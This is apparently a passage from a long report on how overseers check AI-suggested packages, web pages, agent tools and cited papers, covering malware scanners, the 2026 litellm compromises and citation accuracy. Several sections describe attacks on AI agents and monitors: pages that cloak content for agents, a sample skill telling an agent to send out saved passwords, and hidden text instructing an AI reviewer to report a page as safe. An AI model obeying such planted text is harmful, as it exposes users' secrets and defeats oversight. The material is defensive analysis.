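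Hillah and colleagues rely more on age. Their detector looks at packages registered in the past 180 days and gives a suspicion score of 0.40 to one with a single release, 0.30 to one with no named author and 0.25 to one with almost no description. If several rules apply, it uses the highest score. The starting scores are the researchers' own guesses, meant to change as reviewers investigate the flagged packages. For the missing-author rule,

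$$\text{score} = \frac{3 + s}{10 + s + f}$$

where $s$ is the number of flags that reviewers confirm and $f$ is the number they reject. After 20 rejections and no confirmations, the score would fall from 0.30 to 0.10.

In the test, these rules flagged two packages, pyzenith and chartcraft. Both were less than six months old and had no named author. The models had used them because the prompts asked for libraries with those names. Neither was in a database of malicious packages, and Hillah and colleagues stress that both may be legitimate. A filter that blocked only packages scoring above 0.5 would have let both through. The test shows that age and authorship can identify packages for a person to review, but it did not measure how often such packages are malicious.

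In the largest test, reported in *ConfuGuard*, Jiang, Çakar and colleagues (2025) first examined 601 packages that an earlier detector had flagged for their names but that had no known malware. They judged 464 (77 percent) harmless and suspected the rest were being held for later attacks.

Jiang and colleagues' own system looks for names that resemble a popular package, then checks the registry for innocent explanations, such as a shared maintainer or clearly different purposes. They report that these checks cut false alarms from 77 to 13 percent. In its first three months of commercial use, the system found 301 packages that analysts confirmed as attacks. This is good evidence that identity checks help against lookalikes, but an invented name that doesn't resemble a popular package would never reach the registry checks.

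### What each signal costs to fake

A feature helps identify genuine packages only while it is less common among impostors. Suppose 80 percent of genuine packages link to a source repository and 20 percent of impostors do. A link then multiplies the odds that a package is genuine by 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. If every impostor adds a link, the multiplier falls to 0.8 / 1, or 0.8, and the link is no longer evidence in the package's favour.

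*AgentGuard* (2026), which describes another detector of confusing package names, discusses a way to judge how easily attackers can fake a signal. A signal is harder to fake if its value can move in only one direction, as a package's age does, or if the publisher doesn't control it. A package's description meets neither condition, since the publisher can write anything and rewrite it later.

| Signal | How an attacker could fake it | Likely cost |
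|---|---|---|
| Description, author and licence | Type them in | Minutes |
| Link to a source repository | Link to somebody else's project | Minutes |
| Many releases | Upload the same code repeatedly | Minutes |
| No similar popular name | Pick a different invented name | Nothing |
| High download count | Download the package with a script | Some computing and time |
| Age | Wait, or take over an older package or domain | Weeks of delay, or a purchase |
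| Link from the real project's own site | Break into the site or a maintainer's account | A successful attack |

Download counts can mislead even when nobody fakes them. Lanyado's empty package averaged roughly 2,300 downloads a week, nearly half the 5,000 that Jiang and colleagues require to treat a package as popular enough to trust. They acknowledge that attackers can inflate download counts, and they remove a package from the trusted group if their analysts find it suspicious.

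Age is harder to fake, but some attackers wait. Jiang and colleagues studied 240 malicious npm packages with confusing names and found that attackers had added the malware to 32 of them at least five days after release. A rule that rejected packages less than a week old would have stopped react-codeshift on its first day but let it through a week later. It would also reject every new genuine package and, if it applied to each release, urgent security fixes. With web addresses, an attacker can avoid the wait by buying an expired domain that already has links and a history, as journal hijackers have done.

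The hardest signal to fake is a link from the project the package supposedly belongs to. A package page can point to a famous repository without permission, so the overseer has to start with the project's own installation instructions. Hugging Face's instructions name huggingface_hub, so checking them would have exposed Lanyado's package, however old or popular it became. Alibaba's instructions for GraphTranslator would not have helped, because Alibaba doesn't control Hugging Face's tool and had copied the wrong name. An overseer checking react-codeshift would have found no official project, and so would have had a good reason not to run the command.

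## Opening the target and judging what is in it

A package can come from the right owner and still contain malware. Attackers compromised event-stream, a genuine npm package with about 2 million weekly downloads, and used it to steal the keys to Bitcoin wallets. Checking the package's name and project would not have revealed the attack. Web pages, agents' tools and cited papers can have similar problems.

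### Scanning and running packages

The overseer should download a package's files without installing them, because npm can run the package author's scripts during installation, with all the permissions of the person installing it. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that 72 percent of 6,420 malicious npm packages attacked through such scripts. In 21 percent, the JavaScript files were harmless and the malicious command was in the manifest, the file that describes the package, so a scanner that read only the JavaScript would have missed it.

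A static scanner reads the files without running them. It may search for sensitive functions, such as those that start another program, or trace whether the code sends data it collects over the network. In dynamic analysis, the inspector runs the package in a sandbox, an isolated environment with nothing worth stealing, and records what the package does. Metadata helps with both methods. Besides the ownership and age signals, it includes the manifest, which lists install scripts and gives the package's stated purpose. The inspector can compare that purpose with the package's behaviour. For example, a date-formatting library has no obvious reason to contact an unknown server during installation.

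Malware is hard to identify because it uses the same functions as ordinary software. The function that starts a harmless build script can also give an attacker remote control of the machine. Guo and colleagues ran 11 detectors on the malicious packages and on 7,288 popular ones with no known malware. The false positive rates below follow from their published results.

| Detector | Method | Recall | False positive rate |
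|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, static mode | Flags any use of sensitive functions | 98.7% | 86% |
| Packj, trace mode | Also runs the package in a sandbox | 95.5% | 64% |
| IntelGuard | Language model compares code with known attacks | 93.8% | 1.5% |
| GuardDog | Rules and data tracing | 89.9% | 2.5% |
| SAP, best version | Classifier trained on statistical features | 83.5% | 4.3% |
| GENIE | Strict data-tracing rules | 46.1% | 0.1% |
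| SocketAI | Language model judges the code alone | 44.4% | 0.7% |

Packj's static mode catches nearly all malicious packages because it flags nearly every package. GENIE is more selective. One of its rules flags a package only if it collects at least three kinds of system information and sends them all to the same place, so the rule misses malware that collects only two.

IntelGuard's recall was 49 points higher than SocketAI's, although both used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini. IntelGuard gives the model similar cases from a collection built on more than 8,000 reports of past attacks. SocketAI prompts the model to critique its own findings, which often led it to drop correct ones, and reads at most 20 files per package. Guo and colleagues rebuilt SocketAI from its published description, so the commercial product may do better. Either tool may also do better with a current model.

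IntelGuard's lead may be partly an artefact, since some of its reports could describe attacks in the test. GuardDog may also have had an advantage, because the experts who confirmed which packages were malicious used it and another scanner to find suspicious code, and judged only the code those scanners flagged. They could have wrongly discarded malware that both scanners missed.

Trained classifiers can also go out of date. One version of SAP caught 87 percent of the malware from 2021 but only 39 percent of that from 2023. The newer malware was shorter and plainer rather than more sophisticated, so it looked more like ordinary software.

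Nearly half of the packages in this test were malicious, far more than in a real registry. *MalGuard* (2025) describes a detector that scanned all 64,348 packages its developers collected from PyPI over about five weeks. It flagged 144, of which reviewers confirmed 113 as malicious. Most of the false alarms were test uploads, and six were pranks. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports a similar trial on 91,949 packages, in which the detector found about 2.5 malicious packages and raised 2 false alarms a day. A registry's staff could easily review that many. Neither trial measured recall, because nobody inspected the tens of thousands of packages the detectors passed.

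These scanners don't depend on the package's name, so they can catch a slopsquatted package whose name doesn't resemble that of any popular package. They would correctly pass an empty placeholder like the one for react-codeshift, though its owner could add malware the next day.

### Why reading the source is not enough

Programmers write source code, and for many languages a compiler translates it into the program that the computer runs. In his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, described, in stages, an attack that produces a malicious program from clean source code.

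Thompson first altered a compiler so that, whenever it translated Unix's login program, it added a secret password that always worked. The password did not appear in the login program's source, but anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed the alteration.

The compiler was written in C, the language it translates, so an existing version had to compile each new one. Thompson therefore added a second alteration, which recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both alterations into the compiled result. After compiling and installing this version once, Thompson could delete both alterations from the source. From then on, the compiler's clean source produced a corrupt compiler, which compiled the login program's clean source into a program that accepted a secret password.

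Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Running the login program in a sandbox would not have helped much, because it behaves normally until somebody enters the secret password.

Package reviewers face a simpler version of this problem. A project may display its source on GitHub, but its maintainer can upload different files to the registry, so reviewers should inspect the uploaded files. If these include compiled programs, reviewers can build the source themselves and compare their build with the uploaded one. A match is good evidence that the uploader didn't tamper with the program, but it proves little if both builds used the same corrupt compiler. Thompson notes that the attack could also be placed below the compiler, even in hardware microcode, where it would be harder to detect.

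Guo and colleagues found no attempt at evasion in 80 percent of the malicious packages they studied, so scanning is still worthwhile even though it can't prove a package safe.

### Web pages that change with the visitor

A program called a crawler fetches the web page, and classifiers then check it for signs of fraud. Unit 42's system, for example, saves the live content and a screenshot, runs several deep-learning models on them, and keeps monitoring pages that have too little content to judge.

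This works only if the crawler gets the same page the user would. Many phishing sites use cloaking, which means showing different content to different visitors. *From Past to Present*, a 2025 survey of malicious-link detection, describes two methods. The server can recognise a security company's network address and send it a harmless page, or the page can use a pop-up or a puzzle to test whether the visitor is human before it reveals the fake login form. *PhishParrot* (2025) explains that even accurate phishing detectors fail when they keep visiting from the same known environment. Its crawler changes its browser profile to suit the suspected site.

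Websites can also show AI agents a different page than they show the agents' users. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) visited the 10,000 most popular websites both as an ordinary Chrome browser and as ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI's page-fetching program uses, changing only the name. As ChatGPT-User, they got the same page as Chrome on 74 percent of sites, a different page on 5 percent and a refusal on 21 percent.

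Pages also change between visits because of advertisements and rotating headlines, so a simple comparison raises many false alarms. Chen and colleagues therefore fetched each page with the browser before and after the agent's visit. If $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the browser's two copies, $A$ is the agent's copy, and $\delta$ measures how much two texts differ on a scale from 0 to 1, then

$$\text{unexplained difference} = \min\{\delta(B_1,A),\ \delta(B_2,A)\} - \delta(B_1,B_2).$$

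If the browser's two copies differ by 0.10 and the agent's copy differs from the nearer one by 0.45, the unexplained difference is 0.35. Chen and colleagues used a third browser visit, at a random moment, to set a threshold that ordinary changes would rarely exceed. In a controlled test, the full method found 97 percent of the planted differences, with a false alarm rate below 1 percent. Without this calibration, a comparison flagged 7.2 percent of sites by chance.

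Most of the differences look like access control. Content written only for agents was rare, and a site can serve a different page for innocent technical reasons. OpenAI's real fetcher would also get through more often than the study's imitation of it, because sites can verify the real fetcher's network address. The study tested popular sites, so its results don't show how often phishing sites deceive crawlers or agents.

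An overseer should visit a doubtful page in several ways, including from an ordinary browser on a home connection. Matching copies are reassuring, but the site may be responding to something the visits had in common. If an agent is going to act on the page, inspecting the exact copy the agent received is better. If the site refuses to serve the page, the overseer should treat the result as unknown, as with a failed lookup.

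### Tools and skills are instructions

An agent chooses its tools by reading their descriptions, and it follows the instructions in the skills it loads. A skill often contains scripts and other material besides the main instruction file, as *SkillProbe* (2026) explains.

The text of a skill can therefore do harm without any malicious code. For example, a skill for formatting invoices might tell the agent to include the user's saved passwords in a "diagnostic report" and send it to a web address. A code scanner would miss this because there is no malicious code to find. A language model could notice the instruction, but it would have to judge its purpose, as a package scanner does with code, because many legitimate skills also tell an agent to read files and send data somewhere.

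*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) audited 31,132 skills from two public marketplaces with a scanner that combined fixed rules and a language model. It found at least one security weakness in 26.1 percent of them, most often one that could leak data or give the skill extra permissions. Skills with scripts had about twice the odds of a weakness. On 200 hand-labelled skills, the scanner's precision was 86.7 percent and its recall 82.5 percent. If those 200 are typical, the scanner missed slightly more weak skills than it wrongly flagged, and the true share is about 27 percent.

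A weakness can be a careless mistake, so this doesn't mean that a quarter of skills are malicious. But deliberate attacks are common in some places. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco report that one campaign planted more than 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, a public registry, where they made up roughly 20 percent of the contents.

ClawHub now scans skills after they are published, checking for known malware signatures and using a language model to examine the code. *Context Matters* (2026) points out that marketplace scanners flag so many skills that either malicious ones are very common or the scanners raise many false alarms. The paper also analyzes the repository each skill comes from, which can help explain why a skill needs an unusual permission.

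### When the monitor reads hostile text

An AI monitor has to read a page or skill to judge it, and the text may contain instructions meant for the monitor, which is called prompt injection. A page could include instructions for any AI reader to report that the page is safe, or to open another address and send along whatever the reader knows. Unit 42 notes that a person who reaches a fake site still has to enter a password or run a file, whereas an agent may follow the site's instructions without any human decision.

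The text can be invisible to a person. Chen and colleagues looked for it in invisible page elements, comments in the page's code, image descriptions and characters that take up no space. They cite two scans of the web that found tens of thousands of pages with instructions for AI readers. Most of the instructions were crude, and the models in those studies mostly ignored them. An attacker who tests a message against a particular monitor would presumably succeed more often.

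The overseer usually isolates the monitor by running it in a separate environment with no passwords, no access to private files and no way to send messages or install anything. The monitor returns only a short verdict in a fixed format, so it can't pass the page's instructions on to the main agent. *Agent Skill Security* (2026) describes similar protections that limit what each skill may do and isolate it while it runs.

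Isolation limits the damage, but text in the target can still cause the monitor to return a false "safe" verdict. Ordinary software that searches for hidden text provides a second check, because it doesn't follow instructions in the text it scans. The overseer can also treat any text addressed to an AI reviewer as suspicious, though this will cause some false alarms on articles about prompt injection.

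### Does the cited work support the claim?

Opening a cited paper is seldom dangerous, but judging it can take more thought. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions: whether a source exists, whether it supports the particular claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. A small mouse study may be real and support a claim about mice, but still be a poor basis for choosing a medicine.

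SourceCheckup automatically tests whether cited sources support the statements they are attached to. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used it on seven models, with 800 medical questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 percent of answers lacked full support from their sources. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of individual statements lacked support.

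An earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), explains the method in detail. A language model splits each answer into separate statements, and a program downloads the cited pages. The model then compares every statement with every page, and a statement counts as supported if at least one page backs it up. The model's verdicts matched the majority view of three doctors in 88 percent of 284 cases. The doctors agreed with one another 85 percent of the time, so the model was about as reliable as a single doctor.

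| Measure in the 2024 version | GPT-4 with search | GPT-4 without search |
|---|---|---|
| Links that open | 99% | 69% |
| Statements with support | 69% | 42% |
| Answers with every statement supported | 54% | 23% |

A checker that only tested links would have rated GPT-4 with search almost perfect, but sources supported only 69 percent of its statements. More than a fifth of its answers cited nothing. If those answers were of average length and all their statements counted as unsupported, sources supported roughly 87 percent of the statements in the remaining answers. Much of the problem would then be missing citations, which a reader can see without opening any links.

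In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to compare medical claims with papers and used it to test newer models. They put 40 medical questions to GPT-4o and GPT-5 and varied the citation format. With five ordinary formats, 43 to 56 percent of GPT-4o's claims and 45 to 53 percent of GPT-5's had no support in the paper cited, counting only citations that matched a real paper.

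When Jin and colleagues asked for PubMed numbers instead, every citation led to a real paper, but the papers failed to support 96 percent of GPT-4o's claims and 86 percent of GPT-5's. This was the worst support for any of the citation formats. The percentages are rough because the checking model read only titles and abstracts, and it was right about 75 percent of the time on a set of similar claims that experts had labelled. Errors of that size can't explain such a large contrast.

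Models with search do better, though perhaps by less than a reader would assume from their links. Rao and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark in which the linked page supported the claim for 78 percent of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94 percent from Claude with search. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found that when research agents searched more deeply, their factual accuracy fell while simpler measures of citation quality stayed about the same. An overseer who checked only whether links opened and matched the topic would have missed the decline.

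A reviewer can find some errors that sound like a lack of support just by looking up the reference. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises a study of 8,050 references in cardiology reviews that three models wrote with web search. It reports that 11.5 percent of references were problematic for GPT-5.5, 29.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Of the errors, 77 percent were PubMed numbers that belonged to a different article, which a title check would catch, although Yesil Science describes the threat as real papers cited for claims they do not contain. An automated checker caught 60 of 62 problematic references in a test set of 270, and its reported specificity implies about three false alarms.

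### A real paper that does not support its claim

Jin and colleagues also checked 57,000 citations in published clinical guidelines. One guideline states that leg exercises before knee replacement improved patients' physical function 12 weeks after surgery. It cites a randomised pilot study that a reviewer could find in PubMed by its title. The journal and authors are also real, so the citation would pass the checks on existence and identity.

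According to the abstract, however, the study found no lasting benefit from the exercises during the 12 weeks after surgery, and the differences on the relevant secondary outcomes were small and not statistically significant. Patients in both groups may well have improved, since people generally recover after an operation, and this would make the result easy to misread. The study would support the guideline's claim only if the exercise group had improved more than the other group. The exercises might still help, but this study is not evidence that they do.

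The checking model flagged about 2,700 of the 57,000 citations as contradicting their source. Two reviewers examined 100 of these and confirmed 32. At that rate, about 860 of the flagged citations would be real errors, or 1.5 percent of all citations. The method would miss cited papers that don't address the point and contradictions that appear only in the full text.

People made mistakes in citing sources long before they used AI. Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, warned that reference numbers may be "no more than the trappings of credibility" (quoted in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*). In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined 46 studies that had compared about 32,000 statements in medical publications with the works they cite. They estimate that 16.9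 percent of the statements misrepresent their source, and that 8.0 percent do so seriously.

One minor error in one of those studies was writing "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. A serious error was citing sources that never mentioned Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder, to support a claim about memory in that condition. The total also includes citing a review instead of the original study, which many researchers would consider less serious.

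The error rate has not improved since the 1980s. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015), an earlier analysis by the same researchers, reported a higher rate of 25.4 percent, but most of the difference comes from a change in method. Some studies counted only references, although authors often cite the same reference several times. The new analysis estimates the number of citations in those studies, which lowers the rate in the older data to 17.0 percent.

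The statements date from 1984 to 2022, so nearly all predate ChatGPT. Research agents had error rates of 6 to 22 percent in the 2025 benchmark, which is in the same range, though the standards differ too much for a close comparison. Peer reviewers and editors let these human errors through for decades, which is a reason to doubt that ordinary review will catch the same errors from AI.

### What inspection costs

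A lookup usually takes a second or two. Some inspections are nearly as quick, but the thorough ones take much longer.

| Inspection | Time |
|---|---|
| Static scan of a package with GuardDog | 2.6 seconds |
| Sandbox run with Packj | 18 seconds |
| Several rounds of language-model review with SocketAI | 146 seconds |
| Experts judging code that scanners had located | About 2 minutes of expert time per package |
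| A person checking AI answers for a systematic review | 10 to 60 minutes per review |

The first three figures come from Guo and colleagues' tests on packages averaging about 3,000 lines of code. The fourth is based on the 287 hours their three experts spent on 7,787 packages, or about 44 seconds per expert per package. Reading all the code would have taken far longer. The last figure comes from *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews* and covers both judging and fact-checking the answers.

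Guo and colleagues cite an estimate that the average npm package relies on 79 others. Scanning all 80 one after another would take about three and a half minutes with GuardDog and more than three hours with SocketAI. They suggest scanning everything with a cheap tool and using a language model only on what it flags. This saves money, but any malware the cheap tool misses never reaches the language model.

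The amount of work needed to check citations depends on how clearly the answer links its claims to its sources. SourceCheckup compares every statement with every source, so an answer with 6 statements and 2 sources needs 12 comparisons, and a report with 60 statements and 40 sources needs 2,400. If each of the 60 statements names its own source, 60 comparisons may be enough. An AI system's work is therefore much faster to check when it puts each citation directly after the claim it supports.

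The comparisons are getting cheaper. Jin and colleagues' model has only 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and it did about as well as GPT-5 on their tests. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) also notes that small checking models can match large ones at a fraction of the cost. But many claims can't be settled from a paper's abstract, and getting the full text can still be slow or expensive.

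An overseer can avoid repeat inspections by sharing one verdict with everyone who uses the same package, page or paper, provided they all receive exactly the content the inspector examined.

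## Targets that change after they are approved

A registry, website or tool provider may start delivering something else before anyone acts on an inspector's verdict. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. The term comes from a bug within single programs, in which an attacker swaps a file in the instant between a permission check and the write that follows. With packages, tools and papers, the gap can last for months.

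This means that even a perfect inspection expires. If a good target has a constant chance $h$ of turning bad each month, the chance that it is still good $t$ months after the inspection is

$$P(\text{still good}) = (1-h)^t.$$

### A trusted package turns malicious

The Python library litellm lets programs send requests to many AI models and is installed 15 to 20 million times a week. On 24 March 2026 an attacker published two new versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which searched the user's machine for passwords and access keys and sent out what they found. Someone who had inspected litellm the day before would have found the right name, the right owner and clean code.

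The attacker got in through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that the project ran. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and running it exposed a token that allowed uploads to PyPI. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the first user report at 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI staff quarantined the release 1 hour 12 minutes later. By then the bad versions had more than 119,000 downloads, though some were probably from mirrors and scanners.

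The discovery owed a good deal to luck. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how one of the company's machines crashed after a plugin for the code editor Cursor pulled in litellm as an indirect dependency. The malware started a new Python process whenever Python started, so each new process started another. FutureSearch calls this a bug in the malware, and without it the theft might have gone on longer.

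Three days later an attacker used stolen PyPI credentials to publish malicious versions of telnyx, a communications company's Python library. This time, reports from a pool of trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine.

On 21 October, litellm was compromised again. In March the attacker had uploaded files directly to PyPI, so a reviewer could have noticed that version 1.82.8 had no matching release on the project's GitHub page. LiteLLM (2026), the company behind the library, says that in October its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0. A valid signature therefore proved only that the release had come through the official pipeline.

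Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to a master key that somebody committed to a public repository in May. The company noticed and removed the key from view, but never revoked it. In October an attacker used it to obtain the GitHub token of the organisation's owner, and then the tokens of two engineers. Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office, but that week the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could approve one. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

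The accounts of how long the bad versions were available don't all agree.

| Release | PyPI's account | The publisher's account |
|---|---|---|
| litellm, 24 March | 2 h 32 min | About 40 min |
| telnyx, 27 March | 3 h 42 min | Up to 6 h 22 min |
| litellm, 21 October | Not given | About 1 h 43 min on PyPI, 2 h 40 min for Docker images |

PyPI is the better source for March because it runs the registry and has the upload and quarantine times. The 40 minutes in LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) would put the quarantine before the first report PyPI received. Telnyx (2026) says only that the quarantine was in place "by" 10:13 UTC, so its longer figure may be an upper limit.

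### Tools that change behind an approval

Many AI agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A tool provider's server sends the agent a list of tools with descriptions, and the user approves them. *ETDI* (2025) calls it a *rug pull* when a provider maliciously alters a tool after the user has approved it. In its example, a wallpaper tool keeps its name and version number but begins to search the user's documents for financial files and upload them. Typical client programs did not fetch the full definition again before each use and compare it with the approved one, so they did not ask the user to approve the tool again.

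Check Point Research found that once a Cursor user had approved an MCP configuration in a shared project, anyone able to edit the file could replace the approved command, and Cursor would run the new one each time the project opened. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) reports that since version 1.3, released in late July 2025, Cursor has asked for approval whenever an entry changes. But a prompt tied to the file won't appear if the package or server behind the configuration changes while the file stays the same.

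Changes are common in the public MCP registry, though most are probably innocent. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that 51.1 percent had changed their description, packages or web addresses. In 40.6 percent, at least one change left every identifier the same, which Kraishan calls a silent change. Rewritten descriptions account for most of these silent changes. The 370 servers (4.2 percent) that moved to a different host under the same registry name are more worrying. Kraishan expects that most of these were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

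The half that changed are half of the servers with more than one published version, over a period of up to 11 months. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the whole registry and found that 11.9 percent of server records changed within 30 days, and only 3.3 percent of descriptions. On a typical day 1.465 percent of records changed, so the formula for a constant risk would predict

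$$1-(1-0.01465)^{30} = 35.8\%$$

in 30 days, three times too many. The formula assumes that every server is equally likely to change, when in fact the most active 5 percent produced 61 percent of the changes. An overseer who extrapolates from a daily rate will overestimate how quickly an audit goes out of date for most servers, and underestimate it for a few.

Neither study could examine the tools themselves, because the registry stores a short description of each server but not the definitions its tools send to an agent. A tool can also behave differently without any change to its definition. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests behaviour. When someone approves a tool, the system records the tool's answers to a set of test inputs. Before later use, it sends a secret selection of those inputs again, strips out details that always vary, such as timestamps, and compares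 the answers with the record.

They ran this check on 59 tools from 16 real servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools gave answers that differed from the recorded ones even though their version numbers hadn't changed, which doesn't mean that anyone had tampered with them. In a separate experiment with planted impostors, the check reduced the number of an agent's tasks that used corrupted data from 15 to 9 out of 16. It missed altered behaviour that no test input triggered. It would also pass a tool that gives the right answers while copying the user's messages to a stranger.

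### Domains that pass to new owners

The new owner of a lapsed domain inherits the links that journal hijackers exploit and can also receive the old owner's email, which may be enough to take over software. If a package maintainer's address is on a lapsed domain, a stranger can register the domain, request a password reset and receive the email. An attacker took over the Python package ctx this way in May 2022.

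Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?*, found 2,818 maintainer email addresses on expired domains. An attacker who registered those domains could reset the maintainers' passwords and take over 8,494 npm packages. PyPI now checks whether its users' email domains are expiring and stops treating the affected addresses as verified, which blocks password resets through them.

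A domain can also change hands while it is still in use. More than 100,000 websites loaded a script from polyfill.io, a service that helped old browsers display modern pages. A new owner bought the domain in February 2024, and by June it was sending some visitors malicious code. The websites' own pages had not changed, and a check for expiry would have found nothing because the domain had never lapsed.

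### Papers whose standing changes

A journal retracts a paper when it no longer stands behind the findings, because of error or fraud. The text usually stays online with a notice attached. A copy saved on somebody's computer doesn't change, so its hash would still match after the retraction. A retraction can come years after publication. The Lancet published Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism in 1998 and fully retracted it only in 2010.

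Researchers keep citing retracted papers, mostly without mentioning the retraction. In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2021) examined 13,252 passages that cited biomedical papers after their retraction. Only 722 of them (5.4 percent) acknowledged the retraction. Some authors had probably finished writing before the paper was retracted. But the passages read much like those from before the retractions, which suggests that most authors did not know.

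A retraction notice reaches people who go back to the source. The journal marks the paper's web page and publishes a separate notice, and databases such as PubMed link the two. Someone who works from a saved PDF or copies a reference from an old bibliography sees neither. Databases also miss some retractions. Bakker and Riegelman (2018), in *Retracted Publications in Mental Health Literature*, looked up 144 retracted papers on seven platforms and found that 40 percent of the 812 records did not mention the retraction. Only 10 of the papers had a warning everywhere they appeared.

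This has probably improved since 2023, when Crossref acquired Retraction Watch's database of retractions and made it free to use. The reference manager Zotero checks its users' libraries against that database and warns them about matches. This is one of the few ways someone who already has a reference can learn of its retraction without looking for it.

A language model can be in the same position as the reader with the old PDF, because it may have learned a paper's text without the later notice. *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall et al., 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o mini assessed 217 papers that were retracted or had other known problems, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned the retraction or the relevant errors. The model is old and small, and it had no access to search.

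Search alone doesn't solve the problem. In *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025), MIT Technology Review put questions based on 21 retracted papers to several AI research tools. Consensus, which searches the scientific literature, cited 18 of them without a warning. After the company added better retraction data, the tool cited five. The papers it found were real, but it also needed to check whether they had been retracted.

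Links in papers decay too. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Scholarly Context Not Found*, studied more than a million web links in scientific articles from 1997 to 2012. In seven out of ten articles with such links, readers could no longer recover what at least one link had shown when it was cited. Some links stop working, which is called link rot. Others still open but show different content, and this drift is harder to notice because a check that the link opens will still pass. A follow-up by Jones and colleagues (2016), *Scholarly Context Adrift*, compared archived copies from around the time of citation with the live pages and found that over 75 percent had changed. Many of the changes may be trivial, such as a new menu, but a reader can't tell without the old copy.

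### How long a bad target stays in use

An illustrative example shows what regular checking can achieve. Suppose a project has 200 dependencies, each with a 0.1 percent chance of turning bad in any month, and a perfect check runs every 30 days. The project then acquires

$$200 \times 0.001 = 0.2$$

bad targets a month, or one every five months. A dependency is equally likely to turn bad on any day between two checks, so each bad one stays in use for about 15 days on average. Over a year, the chance that at least one of the 200 turns bad is $1 - 0.999^{2400}$, about 91 percent, although each of them has a 98.8 percent chance of staying good.

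Real checks miss things, and people take time to respond. If checks run every $T$ days, each catches a bad target with probability $r$, and removing it takes another $d$ days, then

$$\text{average exposure} = \frac{T}{2} + T\,\frac{1-r}{r} + d.$$

With a monthly check that catches 80 percent and five days to respond, the average exposure grows from 15 days to 15 + 7.5 + 5 = 27.5 days. If the check catches only half, the average is 50 days. The formula assumes that each check is equally likely to succeed, even after earlier checks have failed. But a scanner that can't recognise a kind of malware will miss it every month, and the exposure ends only when somebody updates the scanner or finds the malware another way.

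Checking more often shortens the first two terms, but no realistic schedule would have helped much with litellm. The March versions were on PyPI for 152 minutes, so a daily check at a random time had about an 11 percent chance of falling within that period, and a monthly check about 0.4 percent. A later check of the installed packages could still find the bad version, but by then the attacker might have had the passwords for weeks.

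### Pinning and the fixes it delays

It is better to prevent the change from arriving. Pinning means fixing a dependency to one exact version, usually with a hash of its files, so that the installer rejects anything else. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of litellm installs in March had no pin and fetched the newest version. Users of the project's official Docker image, a package of the software and everything it needs, were not affected because its build pinned the dependencies. Pinned dependencies did not protect image users in October, when the attacker published malicious images as well.

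A version number is weaker than a hash. On GitHub, for example, a project's owner can move a version tag to different code, so PyPI advises developers to record the hash of the exact commit. The record also has to cover indirect dependencies, since litellm got onto FutureSearch's machine as one. A lock file lists every package with its hash. The common command "pip freeze" doesn't produce one, because it records only names and versions.

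Pinning preserves whatever was there. Someone who first pinned litellm on the afternoon of 24 March could have locked in the malware. A hash is most useful when somebody has inspected the content. After the March attack, LiteLLM published hashes for the earlier releases it had audited. Pinning also doesn't work well for a tool that runs on its provider's server. The user can record a hash of the tool's description, but the provider can change the program behind it.

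The main drawback of pinning is that it blocks security fixes. When a project fixes a flaw, everyone, including attackers, can learn that older versions have it, and a pinned copy stays vulnerable until somebody updates the pin. Programs such as Dependabot and Renovate watch for new releases and propose the update, but a person often has to accept it. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites a study which found that developers merged only about a third of such proposals.

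Archived copies involve a similar trade-off. A snapshot of a web page lets a later reader see what the author saw, even if the page has since changed or disappeared. But it omits any later correction, just as a saved PDF omits a later retraction. An overseer who uses an archived copy to establish what a source contained still has to check the live version for corrections or retractions.

### Waiting a few days

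A project can accept updates but wait a few days before installing new releases, so that other people have time to find any malware. A three-day wait would have avoided all three of the 2026 releases described here, because PyPI or the publisher removed them within hours.

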